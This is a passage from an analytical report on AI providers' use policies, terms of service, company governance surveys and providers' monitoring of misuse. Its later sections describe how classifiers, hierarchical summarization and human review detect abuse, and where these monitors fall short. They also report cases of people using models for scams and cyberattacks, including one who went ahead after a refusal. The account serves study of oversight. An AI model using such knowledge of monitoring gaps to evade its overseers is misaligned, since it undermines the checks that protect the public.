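The terms of service are the wider contract around a use policy. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood on November 6, 2025. Two people read each service's terms separately and answered 59 questions about them. Sometimes a third person had to help settle what a contract meant. The two readers had recorded different answers in 29 cases, and in 57 more only one of them had found anything. Customers are unlikely to find these documents easier to interpret than trained readers did.

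None of the six companies gave any assurance about accuracy or performance. All made users solely responsible for keeping both their requests and the model's answers within the rules, and held them liable if a third party complained. All could suspend or terminate an account for a breach, but none explained which breaches would lead to which penalty.

It is reasonable to hold users responsible for what they type, but harder to defend holding them responsible for the answers, as Pandit and colleagues argue, because the provider chose the training data, trained the model and wrote the hidden instructions that accompany each request. The user can only reword the question. Klyman makes the same objection to bans on self-harm content, which may be fair to someone who wants to spread it online but are a poor way to deal with a desperate person who has turned to a chatbot for help.

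These contracts are designed to place losses on others, which matters for the argument that safeguards protect the benefits, because the earlier arithmetic showed that a company has little reason to pay for a safeguard when others bear the loss. However, the contracts cover only consumers, and large business customers can negotiate. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that providers of coding tools, which businesses use heavily, share a baseline of terms but differ in how they allocate risk, handle data and frame liability.

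### From prior approval to monitoring

Until late 2022, OpenAI relied much less on its customers' promises and examined each application before launch. In its review form, the company asked developers for a video of every feature, at most two minutes long, showing what happened when someone entered several different requests, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal.

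The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's current policy shows how the company dismantled this system. On October 25, 2022, it told developers they could launch as soon as they had submitted a shorter form, without waiting for approval. The form asked for about two sentences of description and a brief recording. Developers had to comply with the rules and send an identifier for each end user, which would help OpenAI trace abuse to a person. On November 9, OpenAI stopped requiring registration altogether and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. It released ChatGPT three weeks later.

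OpenAI expected the change to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a statement a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI gave no figures in the statement for misuse under either system. Five months earlier, OpenAI's joint recommendation had still included approval before launch.

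Ending the reviews saved developers a two-day wait, which was short but recurred with each new feature. OpenAI would also have needed more reviewers as it grew. It said that it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications, so most of the delay fell on acceptable ones. Still, the reviews may have led some developers to add a safeguard because they knew somebody would ask about it, and may have kept others from applying at all.

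OpenAI lost the chance to ask developers what their applications were for. A reviewer assessing a tool that ranks job applicants can ask who will see the rankings and whether a person will check the rejections. A system that monitors the tool afterwards records thousands of requests to summarise a CV, each harmless on its own. Monitoring can, however, catch an application that behaved well in a two-minute video and changed six months later. But it generally catches harmful use after the use has begun.

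OpenAI later met both problems in its own marketplaces. Any paying user could publish a customised chatbot in its GPT Store, and *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* reports that the technology news site TechCrunch found numerous examples that appeared to break the store's rules. For the apps that other companies offer inside ChatGPT, OpenAI brought back review before publication, as described in its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Some developers then complained that approval was slow, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*, and OpenAI conceded that their experience needed to improve.

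Factors other than review probably also contributed to the slow start. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) counted more than 300 apps after six months, but reported that they were hard to find and that partner companies had limited what the apps could do.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give other people direct access to its models. Ordinary products with a built-in model don't need this approval. The rule for such resellers makes sense if monitoring is the main safeguard, because a reseller stands between OpenAI and the user.

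### What a company's own policy should contain

A provider writes its policy for all users, so the policy cannot specify which of a company's client files are confidential. The deployer has to write those rules. The following invented policy, for a design agency with forty employees, contains the clauses that such a firm needs.

| Clause | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Approved tools | Use the agency's business account. Do not use a personal account for work. |
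| Data classes | Public material may go into the approved tool. Client documents may go in only if the client's contract permits it. Passwords and health records may never go in. |
| Forbidden uses | Do not rank job applicants or give clients legal advice with a model. Do nothing that the provider bans. |
| Required checks | Before you send or act on an answer, compare every fact, figure and quotation with its source. |
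| Disclosure | Tell the client if a model produced a substantial part of the work. |
| Approval of new uses | Ask the owner of this policy before you connect a model to email, payments or client records. Expect an answer within two working days. |
| Incident reporting | Report a data leak or a harmful error on the same day. Nobody will be punished for a prompt and honest report. |
| Named owner | The operations director answers questions and revises this policy when a provider changes its terms. |

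The list of approved tools provides much of the protection, because the agency can read and negotiate the terms of one business account but not those of forty personal ones. Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six services trained their models on conversations from consumer accounts unless the customer opted out. The sixth was Google, whose privacy policy was not among the terms they examined.

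The approval clause sets a deadline because employees who wait a month for permission may stop asking. The named owner matters because the rules keep changing. In November 2026 alone, an agency that used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had two revised policies to read. Software can enforce some clauses, such as the ban on passwords, but it cannot easily detect whether a designer has checked a quotation.

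Suppose an account manager at the agency is running late on a website and wants a chatbot to check the client's thirty-page contract for what the delay will cost. Because the contract is a client document, she first searches it for the word "confidential" and finds that the agency may share it with suppliers who are bound to secrecy. The operations director confirms that the agency's business account with the chatbot's provider meets that condition. If it did not, she would have to read the contract herself or ask the client.

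She uploads the file and asks what the agency owes for late delivery. The model replies that the penalty is 2% of the fee per week, up to a maximum of 10%, which is $5,000 on a fee of $50,000. The policy requires her to check the figures, so she reads the clause, which the model has quoted correctly. But a schedule at the back raises the maximum to 20%, so the true limit is $10,000. The check takes her ten minutes, much less than reading all thirty pages would, and keeps her from giving her director the wrong figure.

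If she then wants to argue that the penalty is unenforceable, she needs a lawyer. Anthropic's requirements for legal work cover advice to an individual about their rights, or documents prepared for them to sign, so they don't apply to an agency reading its own contract with another company. They would probably apply if the model drafted a contract for a freelance illustrator to sign. A qualified person would then have to review the contract, and the agency would have to tell the illustrator that it had used AI.

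A colleague in a hurry might instead paste the contract into a personal Claude account, notice the wrong figure and click the thumbs-down button. Under the consumer terms that Pandit and colleagues examined, Anthropic could then use the conversation, including the client's contract, for training, even if the colleague had opted out. The director can act only if the colleague reports the mistake, which is why the policy protects the colleague from punishment.

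### What the law adds

Legislators have mostly let companies decide what to put in their use policies. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their use policies to the EU's AI Office and to businesses that build on the models. As Klyman points out, it does not require providers to enforce those policies or to ban any particular use in them. China's 2023 rules go further, requiring providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service. Chinese guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks that providers must address, from false information to subverting state power.

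The AI Act also places duties on deployers. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff understand AI well enough to use it (Article 4). People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious (Article 50). Deployers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, must assign human oversight to competent people and keep records (Article 26). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed shifting the training duty to governments and postponing the high-risk rules, so companies can no longer safely rely on the 2024 text and its dates when planning compliance.

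Older law may matter just as much to the contracts. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a term may be unfair if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied are potentially unfair in this sense. Theirs is a legal argument, not a court's ruling, but it means that a provider cannot be sure of escaping liability because a customer clicked "accept". They also found that Mistral barred its customers from reporting a serious incident to an authority unless AI law required it.

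The United States relies on state laws, which vary. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer asks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk systems in 2024, which includes duties for deployers, but postponed its start date.

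At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These deadlines implement an accord signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the audit criteria are settled.

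## What surveys of businesses and employees report

Consultancies and researchers mostly survey managers and employees to learn how common companies' AI rules are and what difference they make, since the written rules themselves do not show this. Many of these surveys only count policies, which shows how widespread a safeguard is but not whether companies without it lose anything. Questions about what a policy changed, or what keeps a company from using AI more, address that more directly.

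### How many companies have a policy

The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for practices meant to keep AI safe, fair, private and reliable, so these policies may cover much more than who can use a chatbot.

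The institute conducted the survey with a consultancy. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in these areas. They probably know their employers' policies well, but a company that employs such a person is also more likely to have a policy. The previous survey, reported in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. Some of the fall from 24% to 11% may therefore come from a change in who answered.

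The figure comes from a question about the effects of companies' policies, and one of the listed answers was that the company had not implemented any. A company whose only policy was a page of principles that nobody read could truthfully have chosen another answer.

WorkNest, a British firm that advises employers on staffing and employment law, surveyed more than 500 employers in 2025. It found that 54% had no AI policy, another 24% were developing one, and only 13% had clear, documented rules (Williams, 2025, *Over half of firms lack clear AI policy as risks mount*).

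The lowest figure is from New Zealand, where MyHR, which sells software and advice on managing staff, reported in November 2026 that 87% of workplaces used AI but only 5.7% of those had an AI policy. *Guardrails lag in Kiwi workplaces amid widespread AI use* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 2.3% of employers with up to five staff had a policy, compared with 14.3% of those with more than 100. Tilo gives no sample size, and MyHR seems to have drawn on its own customers. A survey that counts written policies will also miss rules that small employers explain in person.

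These results are not necessarily contradictory, since a governance specialist at a multinational and a café owner work in very different businesses. A single rate of policy adoption is therefore informative only if the group it describes is identified. Adoption is probably rising overall. In a 2023 McKinsey survey of 1,684 people, only 21% of those who reported using AI at work said their employer had a policy on how staff could use it (Tech Brew, 2023).

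WorkNest, MyHR and McKinsey also have a commercial interest in the subject, because each sells help to companies that feel unprepared. This gives them a reason to ask about gaps and publicise the widest ones, though it does not make their numbers false.

If Tilo's figures are roughly right, most New Zealand workplaces adopted AI without any written policy. That would count against the simplest version of the argument, that missing safeguards keep companies away from AI. These workplaces may still be using AI timidly or suffering losses they have not noticed.

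### What managers think their policies achieved

The AI Index survey's list of effects is more informative than its count of policies. The first two columns below show the percentages Stanford HAI published, which include companies with no policy. Those companies were unlikely to report any effect from one, so the last two columns divide each figure by the share of companies that had a policy (76% in 2024 and 89% in 2025).

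| Reported effect | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | With a policy, 2024 | With a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better business operations | 32% | 36% | 42% | 40% |
| More customer trust | 26% | 30% | 34% | 34% |
| More adoption by users | Not listed | 29% | Not listed | 33% |
| Better business outcomes, such as revenue | 21% | 28% | 28% | 31% |
| Fewer incidents | 17% | 25% | 22% | 28% |
| No significant effect | 18% | 20% | 24% | 22% |
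| Faster launch of products | 14% | 19% | 18% | 21% |
| Slower launch of products | 12% | 16% | 16% | 18% |

Stanford HAI reports that more organisations credited their policies with better operations in 2025 than in 2024. The number rose only because more organisations had policies. Among organisations with policies, the share fell slightly, from 42% to 40%. This correction assumes that nobody who reported having no policy also chose an effect. McKinsey's own figures for the earlier survey support the correction, since they give 42% for better operations, 34% for trust and 22% for fewer incidents among companies that had invested in responsible AI.

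The answers on speed are the best evidence here of the burden safeguards impose. Across all companies, 19% of managers said policies brought products to market faster and 16% said slower. With about 500 respondents, a three-point gap could easily be chance, so the answers do not show that policies generally speed companies up or slow them down. Some policies may well save time by settling in advance what a product team can do, while others may add delay by requiring a committee's review.

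Of the managers surveyed, 29% said that policies increased adoption by users. If a policy can raise adoption, its absence can presumably hold adoption back. But these managers were comparing their company with how they imagined it would be without a policy. Many of them were also responsible for the policies, so they were partly judging their own work.

The answers about incidents show why such judgements need checking. A quarter of respondents said policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, but only 8% of organisations reported having had any, the same share in 2025 as in 2024. A policy might have reduced a company's incidents to zero, or managers might have been thinking of mistakes too small to count as incidents elsewhere in the survey. Some may also have chosen "fewer incidents" because that is what a policy is supposed to achieve.

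The 8% figure may be too low, since a company that does not monitor its AI will find few incidents. Among the organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. These changes are uncertain because 8% of 500 organisations is only about 40.

### What holds companies back

The same survey asked what stood in the way of using agents throughout the business. Security and risk concerns were named by 62%, compared with 38% each for technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty. Findings like this are probably the most quoted evidence that companies need safeguards before they can benefit. This one shows that many people responsible for AI believe risk is holding their company back.

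Respondents could name several obstacles, and the percentages add up to about 300, so the average respondent named about three. The survey therefore does not show that 62% of companies would expand their use if they had better safeguards. A company that solved its security problem might still be held back by its budget, which 34% named, or by unclear business value, which 32% named. People whose job is to manage risk are also likely to mention it.

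Gaps in the tools and controls for responsible AI were an obstacle for 36% of respondents. This answer is less prominent than fear of agents, but it is a more direct complaint about missing safeguards. Someone can also fear agents because no known safeguard would make them safe enough.

*Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 large companies by the Indian technology firm Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rule-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and 16% thought their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents. Infosys and HfS concluded that the current limit was containment rather than capability.

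That conclusion fits the argument, but keeping an agent on simple tasks is itself a safeguard. It prevents some failures and gives up some value, like the wrongly blocked refunds in the earlier arithmetic. The companies may be losing benefits because they lack good safeguards and rely on this crude one, or they may be right that their agents aren't reliable enough for harder tasks. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Infosys sells services to companies that want to overcome the obstacle.

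*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports McKinsey's annual survey on the use of AI, found that the share of large companies using agents at scale in at least one part of the business rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. Among companies with revenue below $1 billion, the share stayed at 22%. Security worries evidently did not stop many large companies from expanding their use of agents, though they may have slowed the expansion. One company in five said that the cost of running AI had constrained its use.

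Companies also face obstacles to building safeguards. In Stanford HAI's AI Index survey, 59% of respondents cited gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51% a year earlier, and 48% cited a lack of budget or other resources. Only 14% cited a lack of executive support. Respondents seem to have done less about the risks of AI agents than about the more familiar problem of inaccurate answers. Although 44% considered autonomous or unintended actions a relevant risk, only 29% were actively working to reduce it. For inaccurate answers, the figures were 74% and 71%.

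### Do safer companies make more money?

Tinkoff and colleagues come closest to connecting safeguards with profit. They surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. They classed a respondent's company as a "high performer" if the respondent attributed at least 5% of its operating profit to AI and described the value it had gained as significant. They compared the 92 respondents from high performers with 1,429 others whose companies used AI regularly.

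The high performers were more likely than the others to say they had determined how and when a person needed to check a model's output. They were also working to reduce more kinds of risk, and were much more likely to be addressing unauthorised or unintended actions and AI-driven attacks on technical weaknesses. A similar difference in human checks had already appeared in the 2025 survey, according to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*.

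It would be easy to conclude that the safeguards produced the profit, but the high performers differed from the others in many other ways.

- Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, against one-quarter of the others.
- They were more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI.
- They were twice as likely to have senior leaders who showed commitment to AI, and twice as likely to have a set way of measuring its impact.
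- In most parts of the business, they were more than three times as likely to be using agents at scale.

A well-run company with money to spend may write good rules for human checks and also profit from AI, even if the checks add nothing to the profit. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 companies are well run. Being well run makes a company more likely to have checks and to be a high performer, but the checks have no effect on performance.

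| | Well-run companies | Other companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Companies with human checks | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| High performers | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| High performers with human checks | 32 | 6 | 38 |

Whether or not they have checks, 20% of the well-run companies and 2.5% of the others are high performers. Yet 38 of the 60 high performers (63%) have checks, compared with 362 of the remaining 940 companies (39%). A survey of these companies would find this 24-point gap even though the checks do nothing for profit.

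Success may also lead companies to adopt safeguards. When a company relies heavily on agents, more can go wrong, so it has more reason to guard against problems. Alexander Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, made a related point about an earlier group of high performers, which reported more negative consequences from AI than their peers did. He attributed this to their using AI in more critical work. They also did more to reduce the risks. By this explanation, safeguards accompany ambitious use of AI. They may still be necessary for it, but a comparison of averages cannot establish that.

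The profit figures are also uncertain, because Tinkoff and colleagues relied on respondents' estimates rather than company accounts, and few people can say what share of their employer's profit comes from AI. A manager who is enthusiastic about AI might overestimate both the profit and the quality of the checks. The group is so small that, even if the 92 were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

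The comparison also leaves out the roughly 200 respondents whose companies did not use AI regularly. If a lack of safeguards had kept some of those companies from doing so, the comparison would miss the clearest examples of lost benefit.

Following the same companies over time would help show whether those that introduced human checks in one year saw their profits from AI rise more in the next than similar companies that did not. McKinsey has some of the data for such a study, because 552 people completed its survey in both 2025 and 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues used those people's answers to check their findings on jobs. But if 6% were high performers, there would be only about 33 to study.

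The overall trend does little to support the argument. The share of companies without responsible-AI policies fell sharply between the two AI Index surveys. In Tinkoff and colleagues' surveys, however, the share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI was about the same in 2026 as in 2025, at 37%, and the share of high performers stayed at about 6%. The two sets of surveys covered different people, and policies may take longer than a year to raise profits. Still, if the lack of a policy had been the main obstacle to profit, some improvement should have appeared by now.

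In McKinsey's survey on trust, organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to attribute over 5% of operating profit to AI. McKinsey concludes that such spending is "not a tax on innovation" but enables value. Company size may explain the link, because only large companies can easily spend $25 million on responsible AI, and they use AI more extensively regardless of that spending. Among organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend that much, whereas most of those with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million.

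### Managers' answers and employees' answers

Surveys of managers can show what rules companies have issued, but not whether those rules have reached employees. For its September 2026 report, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 314 American executives and business leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. According to *Companies are scaling AI. Do employees know how to use it?* (Dunham, 2026), 55% said their organisations were developing role-specific guidelines on working with AI agents, up from 21% a year earlier. The survey also found that 49% had defined high-risk uses in which agents could not make decisions alone, and 70% had dashboards for monitoring AI.

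Employees cannot yet follow guidelines that their company is still developing. The 21% came from a survey of 130 leaders (Lichtenberg, 2025, *From 'fear factor' to 'cognitive fatigue'*), while KPMG (2026) surveyed 204 in the spring. The 34-point increase is too large to dismiss as chance, though it may partly result from surveying different companies.

The share of leaders in KPMG's survey who were confident in their organisation's ability to govern AI rose from 57% to 73% in a single quarter. Companies can hardly have improved their controls that much in three months, so some of the increase probably reflects a change in mood. Confidence is also a poor measure of safeguards, because managers can be very confident without having looked for problems.

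Employees give less reassuring answers. In May 2026, only 25% of American employees told the polling company Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI, Dunham reports. The executives KPMG surveyed could still be right, because Gallup's employees did not all work for billion-dollar companies, and a plan for integrating AI is different from a rule about which files to keep out of it. But the surveys would also differ in this way if management had approved a policy that staff had never heard of.

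BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 8,989 regular users of AI. Managers and leaders found the guidance on how to spend the time AI saved clearer than frontline staff did. Such guidance is not a safeguard, but more than half of the frontline staff did not put the saved time into strategic work. A lack of ordinary management may therefore be one reason companies miss some of AI's benefits.

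*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is the best-known survey of what employees do with AI. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Nearly half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and nearly half had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to public AI tools. About two-thirds had relied on a model's output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

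Only about 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. A larger share broke workplace rules, which can happen even without an AI policy. For example, an employee who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot can breach an old confidentiality rule at a company that has never mentioned AI.

People have reasons to hide such behaviour even in an anonymous survey, so the true rates could be higher. But employees may not know which information their employer considers sensitive or whether a tool counts as public. Someone who uploads last year's published accounts might give the same answer as someone who uploads a customer's bank details. The survey therefore shows that careless use is common, which suggests that the probability of failure, p, in the earlier formula is far from negligible, but it does not measure the loss, L.

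Workplaces also seem to fall short in checking AI output. In a McKinsey survey of 1,491 business professionals in July 2024, only 27% said that employees reviewed everything their company generated with AI before using it, according to MarketingProfs. Reviewing everything would waste time at a company that mainly uses AI to draft internal emails, so the other 73% were not all careless. The Melbourne figure on unevaluated output is more worrying because it covers output that people had relied on.

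Evidence on unapproved use, often called "shadow AI", is less precise. In a 2026 report by Qualtrics, which sells survey software, 12% of employees in New Zealand said they used only AI tools that their company provided, compared with 20% worldwide, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is now every employee's secret HR adviser*. The other 88% were not necessarily breaking rules, since some may use no AI and others may have permission to use their own accounts.

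Employment Hero's *The New Zealand AI Paradox* describes New Zealand workers who teach themselves AI through social media and present its output without saying that AI produced it. The company, which sells employment software, surveyed 3,290 business leaders and 5,454 workers in four countries in April and May 2026. It blames workplaces for not keeping up with their staff. Clear rules might persuade such workers to disclose their use of AI, but a ban could also teach them to hide it better.

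These answers suggest that a lack of rules does not stop employees from using AI. They often use it without checking its output or telling anyone, so losses are more likely to come from errors and leaks than from employees avoiding AI. This is closer to the pattern in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, in which unverified work accumulates, than to a workforce waiting for guardrails. Some cautious employees may well be waiting, but surveys of AI users will miss them.

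### Danish surveys linked to official records

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided some of these problems in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots looked especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard were not selling anything to the employers, and they linked each worker's answers to official records of earnings and hours instead of relying on workers' impressions of how AI had affected their pay.

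Among workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, 83% had done so, compared with 47% of those without encouragement. Many employers also provided their own chatbots and trained their staff, and these efforts were associated with greater use, smaller differences in use between groups of workers, and more reported benefits. This fits the idea that user education helps people get more from the models. But employers often combine encouragement, training and an approved tool, so it is hard to tell how much each one adds. Employers may also encourage chatbots most where the tools are already useful.

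Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but official records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations Humlum and Vestergaard studied. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Employers that encouraged chatbot use had more users, but those users did not visibly earn more or work less.

Benefits might appear somewhere other than pay. An employer could keep the gain as profit, or a teacher could use a saved hour to prepare a better lesson, and the records would show neither. The models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the small time savings are weak evidence of what agents can do now. A more basic problem for the argument about safeguards is that employers can encourage chatbot use without restricting it. An employer could urge everyone to use a chatbot without writing any rules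 about customer data, and the 36-point difference in use would still appear.

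## What monitoring of real use has found

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Providers have a more direct source, because every request passes through their computers and they can search the records for misuse. Some employers keep similar records. These records are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers, but they omit unrecorded use, and people who search them mostly find the kinds of misuse they are looking for.

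With GPT-3, OpenAI prepared mainly for political disinformation but then found medical spam and other misuse as well. After its pilot study showed that limits on answer length did little to prevent violations, staff came to think that short posts promoting misleading material might be the greater danger. In the earlier formula, the limits blocked some value (b) but prevented almost no failures (r). OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

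### From a suspicious account to a ban

Monitoring often starts with facts about an account rather than the content of its messages. One sign of possible misuse is a sudden burst of activity, which Anthropic's staff compare with normal use (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that wrote in Chinese, were busiest during office hours in mainland China and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Many honest customers fit that description, so such signals can justify a closer look but not a ban.

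Anthropic checks content with software called classifiers, which are versions of Claude that each detect one kind of breach while the conversation continues. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a few cases, can stop the reply. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists other sources of warnings, including blocklists, software that recognises copies of known files, and user reports.

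Checking messages one at a time misses misuse when each message is harmless by itself. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic monitored for such misuse when it first let Claude operate a computer. A model condenses each exchange into a short summary. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and describes the overall pattern, rates how harmful it seems and cites typical exchanges.

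A human reviewer reads the report and, if it suggests a breach, reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others, in case the cited ones are misleading. When staff compared the short summaries with the original exchanges, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. These figures don't measure how many abusers the system misses.

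According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers read flagged material with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour. They then confirm a breach, pass the case on for closer investigation or dismiss it. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

The penalty depends partly on how serious the breach is and whether the user has broken the rules before. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on violations across the whole account, so an honest online shop could receive a warning because of a few fraudsters among its customers. The shop can protect itself by sending a scrambled identifier for each customer, which helps Anthropic trace breaches to the people responsible (Anthropic, *API safeguards tools*).

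Users can appeal bans, and some bans are mistakes. On June 5, 2026, a fault caused OpenAI to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and the problem lasted nearly three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026).

Finally, investigators turn their findings into changes to classifiers, policies and products, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes. Open-ended monitoring can reveal gaps in the rules. For example, Anthropic's summaries flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm staff had not specifically listed.

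### The abuse that providers report

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The full version of that October report describes offenders who added AI to their existing methods, used several companies' models, or returned after a ban.

One group, probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. It used OpenAI's models to write advertisements, run a flirtatious chatbot, translate between supervisors and workers, and analyse its accounts. Some users identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI thought the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed and could not verify their claims.

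A model's refusal does not necessarily stop the user from going ahead. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. In another operation, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more than the use of AI. The amount of abusive text a provider finds is therefore a poor measure of harm.

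Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some more serious cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance of dissidents and weapons development. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just answering questions. One group stole a company's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such traffic appears to the provider to come from a legitimate customer, so monitoring deployers' accounts can protect them as well as detect their own misuse.

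In early 2025, Sumers and colleagues had reported that the worst real misuse of Claude's computer-use feature, apart from known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. The contrast with the later cases does not show how much misuse has grown, because the earlier finding concerned one new feature, while the later cases were the most notable that Anthropic found across a wider range of uses. The company says these cases "aren't typical misuse".

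OpenAI also says that ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps commit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This may well be true, since anyone who receives a suspicious message can ask about it. But scammers have reason to hide their purpose, so OpenAI will find them harder to count than people checking messages.

### Why bans do not measure misuse

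Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported in the page's January edition for the second half of 2025. Anthropic's earlier totals were 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025).

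Misuse may not have increased eightfold. Calculating a rate would require the total number of accounts, which Anthropic does not give alongside the bans. The number of bans also covers more than harmful use, because Anthropic bans people for breaching its terms of service or opening an account in an unsupported country. OpenAI similarly deactivates some accounts because their owners have not completed an identity or age check.

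One person or business can also run many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and resold access to Claude in violation of its regional restrictions. Such networks replace each banned account with a new one. Banning all of one network's accounts could add tens of thousands to the total number of bans while stopping at most one business.

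Better detection can raise the number of bans even while misuse falls. In this invented example, a provider has a million accounts in both years and bans nobody by mistake.

| | Accounts misusing the model | Share detected | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Second year | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |

Misuse halves, but bans rise by half. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the problem was getting worse.

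Providers' findings also depend on their tools. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American centre that handles suspected child sexual abuse. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads with known material, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. People may upload more known material than new material, but known material is also much easier to detect.

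Anthropic finds some of its mistaken bans through appeals. It reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals in late 2024, or about 4%, and 42,000 after 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 11%. A reversal usually means that an honest user lost access for a time. The rate may have risen because bans became less accurate or because Anthropic became more willing to correct them. Neither percentage applies to bans in general, because appeals in 2026 amounted to only 3.5% of bans. The operator of a fraudulent network has little reason to appeal, and an innocent customer may move to a rival instead.

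Official reporting has not solved these problems. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish figures on content moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that OpenAI includes warnings in its count of suspensions. It cautions against direct comparisons between services or periods. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the required format does not always suit a service like Claude.

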